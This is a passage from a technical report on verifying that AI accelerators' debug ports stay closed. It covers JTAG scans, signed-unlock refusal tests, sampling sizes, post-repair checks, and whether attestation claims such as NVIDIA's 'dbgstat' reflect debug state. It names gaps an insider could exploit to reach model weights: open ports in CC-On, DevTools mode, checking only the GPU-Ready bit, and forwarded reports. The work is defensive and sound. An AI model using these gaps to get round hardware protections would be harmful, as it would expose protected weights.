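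Some ports open only intermittently, depending on small differences in timing. If a port opens on 1% of boots, a tester needs about 300 boots for a 95% chance of seeing it open at least once. At two minutes per boot, that takes ten hours, which is reasonable for a few sample devices but not for a whole shipment.

A port that doesn't respond isn't necessarily closed, because a loose cable produces the same result. The tester should first use the same equipment to connect to an unlocked laboratory unit. On a closed Caliptra chip, the tool should still find the lifecycle controller's TAP and no other.

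The tester should then try every JTAG instruction, including the undocumented ones. An eight-bit instruction register allows only 256 instructions. It's safest to use a spare chip in case one of them damages it.

Access over PCIe needs its own test. Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's registers but couldn't establish what every visible register does. A buyer with both locked and unlocked laboratory units could learn more by comparing scans of the two. Registers that respond only on the unlocked unit probably belong to debug functions, and the vendor should explain any that respond on both.

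### Tests that the chip should refuse

The next tests need signed requests that are wrong in one specific way. The factory should program the laboratory units with separate test keys, so that nobody has to send false requests to the production signing service.

| Request | Correct result |
|---|---|
| A reply with only one of the two required signatures | Refuse |
| A valid reply from an earlier session | Refuse |
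| A valid reply that arrives after the chip has restarted | Refuse |
| A reply with the right nonce but another chip's identifier | Refuse |
| A request for level 1 signed with the level 3 keys | Refuse |
| A reply whose level changed after signing | Refuse |
| A request for a level that doesn't exist | Refuse |
| A valid request with the debug-intent pin low | Refuse |
| A valid request for level 3 | Open only the level 3 functions |

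The last test is necessary because a chip with a broken unlock function would pass all the others by refusing everything. After each refusal, the tester should scan the port again. The error message and the gate are separate parts of the design, so a chip could report a failure and still leave the port open.

The laboratory should combine the valid request with the memory-clearing test from the section on boot order.

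### How many devices to test

Thiergart and colleagues require buyers to assess "a sample" of accelerators but don't give a size. The right size depends on what the buyer is looking for.

In the earlier example, a buyer checks 300 of 10,000 accelerators at random with a perfect test. If someone has altered 10 of the 10,000, each altered device has a 97% chance of being outside the sample. The chance that all ten are outside it is roughly 0.97^10, or 74%, so the buyer has about a 26% chance of finding at least one. The table gives the results for other numbers of altered devices.

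| Altered devices among 10,000 | Chance of finding at least one by testing 300 | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |
| 10 | 26% | About 2,590 |
| 100 | 95% | About 295 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 1 |

The last row represents a design flaw, which is in every device, so the laboratory needs only a handful of samples to look for such flaws and can spend days on each sample. The samples should come from every production batch, because the factory may have changed the fuse settings or the chip design between batches.

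Even the low figures above are optimistic for targeted tampering, where an insider needs only one open port on the right machine, because real tests miss some altered devices. If a test detects an altered device 80% of the time, the chance of finding at least one of the ten falls from 26% to 22%. The buyer also has to choose the sample, because if the supplier does, a dishonest employee can leave out the altered units.

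Some checks are quick enough to perform on every device. If a technician needs ten minutes to scan the ports and read the lifecycle states in an eight-GPU server, checking all 1,250 servers takes about 208 hours. These checks would catch an accelerator that arrived with an open port or in the MANUF state, but they wouldn't catch an altered chip that still returns the expected results.

A stronger version of the SL5 rule would therefore require full laboratory tests on a sample and a shorter check of every accelerator. The draft's separate rule on physical inspection could then focus on the hidden alterations that neither the tests nor the check would detect.

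### Checks after a repair

A repaired machine needs its own test because the results from the original shipment don't cover changes made during the repair. The operator should record each accelerator's identity, lifecycle state, JTAG scan results and attestation measurements at acceptance. After a repair, someone other than the technician should repeat the checks and compare the results with that record.

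Every difference needs to match work recorded in the repair ticket. A new identity is normal if the technician replaced the accelerator but suspicious if the ticket lists only a cable. Legitimate repairs can change the measurements too, as NVIDIA's HBM3 repairs do on some Hopper GPUs. If the repair involved a debug unlock, the scan should include a warm reset, for the reason given in the section on boot order.

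### How attestation can carry the debug state

These tests show a port's state on the day of the test. Attestation can provide newer evidence from every machine without anyone opening a server, but only if the accelerator includes its debug state in its attestation report.

One way is to make the chip's identity depend on that state. In simplified form, the chip calculates its signing key at startup from this value:

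*key secret = hash(device secret, firmware measurement, debug state)*

If the debug state changes, the chip gets a different key, and the remote party doesn't recognise the signature. Gu and colleagues report that the H100 derives its attestation key in a similar way, from a secret in the fuses and measurements of specific firmware. But if debug state isn't one of the inputs, opening a port wouldn't change the key. Caliptra replaces the UDS with another value in debug mode, which has the same effect as including debug state in the calculation.

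This method doesn't depend on trustworthy firmware if the hardware supplies the debug state before any firmware runs. But the chip calculates the key only at startup, so it has to erase the key or restart if a port opens later. The remote party also can't tell from an unfamiliar key whether the machine is under repair or counterfeit.

The other way is to state the debug status in the signed report. This is easier to interpret and can reflect changes after startup. However, if firmware writes the status, compromised firmware could report an open port as closed. Using both methods provides better evidence than using either alone, but an attacker with a stolen attestation key could still forge the report.

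A report also goes out of date. Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026), in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, propose a common format for reports that cover both an Intel processor and NVIDIA GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. They point out that the result reflects the system's state only at the time the evidence was collected. If an operator requests a report once an hour, a port could be open for almost an hour before the next report. The operator should therefore also request a report after every restart and treat any unexplained loss of contact as a restart. Thiergart and colleagues call for continuous verification of attestation, with a log that reveals tampering.

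### NVIDIA's confidential computing modes

NVIDIA describes three modes for the H100:

- CC-Off is normal operation, with no confidential computing features.
- CC-On turns on all the protections, including the firewalls around the GPU. It also disables performance counters, which an attacker could use to infer what a program is doing.
- CC-DevTools follows the same workflow as CC-On, but with the protections disabled and the performance counters enabled, so that developers can find out why a program is slow.

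The host, through PCIe, and the BMC can both change the mode. A server administrator could therefore put a GPU into DevTools mode, but this requires a reset, during which the firmware clears the GPU's memory.

According to release notes from NVIDIA (2025), attestation fails if it detects that a GPU started in DevTools mode, but the operator has to check the result. In CC-On mode, the driver accepts no work until the user or the attestation software sets a "GPU-Ready" bit, whereas in DevTools mode the bit is already set. Software that checks only this bit could therefore send weights to an unprotected GPU.

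A GPU's confidential-computing mode does not prove that its JTAG port is closed. NVIDIA defines the three modes in terms of firewalls, encryption and performance counters, and none of the definitions mentions a JTAG port, so the port could be open in CC-On or closed in DevTools. An open port might be just as damaging in CC-On, because NVIDIA leaves the H100's HBM unencrypted on the grounds that memory inside the package is safe from everyday physical attack tools. A debugger that could reach HBM would bypass the package's protection.

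Many training clusters may not be able to use CC-On. In August 2025, NVIDIA's standard confidential mode supported one GPU per virtual machine. A separate mode, Protected PCIe, covered eight Hopper GPUs in one server but didn't encrypt traffic between them. A buyer who plans to train with confidential computing off should ask whether the GPUs can still provide a signed report of their debug state.

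### What NVIDIA discloses about debug state

The "dbgstat" claim in NVIDIA's attestation results is more relevant than the mode. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, it indicates whether "GPU debug facilities" are enabled or disabled. *nvSwitch Claims* lists the same claim for the switches that connect the GPUs. Neither definition mentions JTAG.

The claim's name comes from RFC 9711, an internet standard for attestation results that NVIDIA follows, but companies use it for different things. Intel's profile of the format applies the claim to debug facilities "like JTAG" and to diagnostic hardware built into chips. Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims* uses the same name for the debug status of a software image. NVIDIA's claim may well cover JTAG, but the name alone doesn't establish that, so a buyer should get it in writing.

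The possible values also limit what a report can prove. Google Cloud reports "disabled-since-boot" for production images, meaning debugging has been off for the whole session. NVIDIA lists only "enabled" and "disabled", so if the port can close without a restart, a GPU that someone debugged an hour earlier might still report "disabled". The standard also has values for permanently closed ports, which would help buyers who choose that option.

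*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that hardware prevents changes to the GPU's firmware between loading and the next reset. If this includes changes made through a debugger, it would stop an insider from replacing firmware after the signature check. The buyer should ask NVIDIA whether it includes them, and whether "dbgstat" gets its value from the gate itself or from a firmware setting.

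A demonstration would be more convincing than a written answer. NVIDIA could request an attestation report from a laboratory GPU while its JTAG port is open. If the report still shows "disabled", the claim doesn't cover JTAG. The same demonstration would work for other makers' accelerators.

### Using the debug claim in practice

NVIDIA's *Command Reference* includes a sample policy that accepts a machine only if every result comes from a GPU with secure boot on and debugging disabled. An operator can build on this policy, but it doesn't check how many GPUs responded or which ones they are. A server with eight GPUs should return eight results that match the operator's list. The switches need a separate rule.

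Operators on isolated networks have to verify reports locally. NVIDIA supports this but warns that local information about revoked certificates may be out of date. The oldest version of NVIDIA's claims includes "dbgstat" only in results from the company's remote service, while versions 2.0 and 3.0 also include it in results from the local verifier.

The policy should also cover the host, because closing every port on a GPU offers little protection if a debugger can access the virtual machine that sends it the weights. Kostal and colleagues list a separate flag that shows whether a virtual machine is in debug mode, which lets the host read the machine's private memory and processor state. Other flags show whether debugging is enabled in the boot process, the operating system or the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines).

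Their format also has an optional field that shows whether all the components are provably bound to each other. This could help expose a GPU report forwarded from another computer, a trick that worked in the TEE.fail research. However, the proposal assumes that GPUs don't share confidential data over links such as NVLink, which large training jobs depend on. A training cluster's operator would therefore need to extend the format or keep checking each machine against its own list of installed parts.
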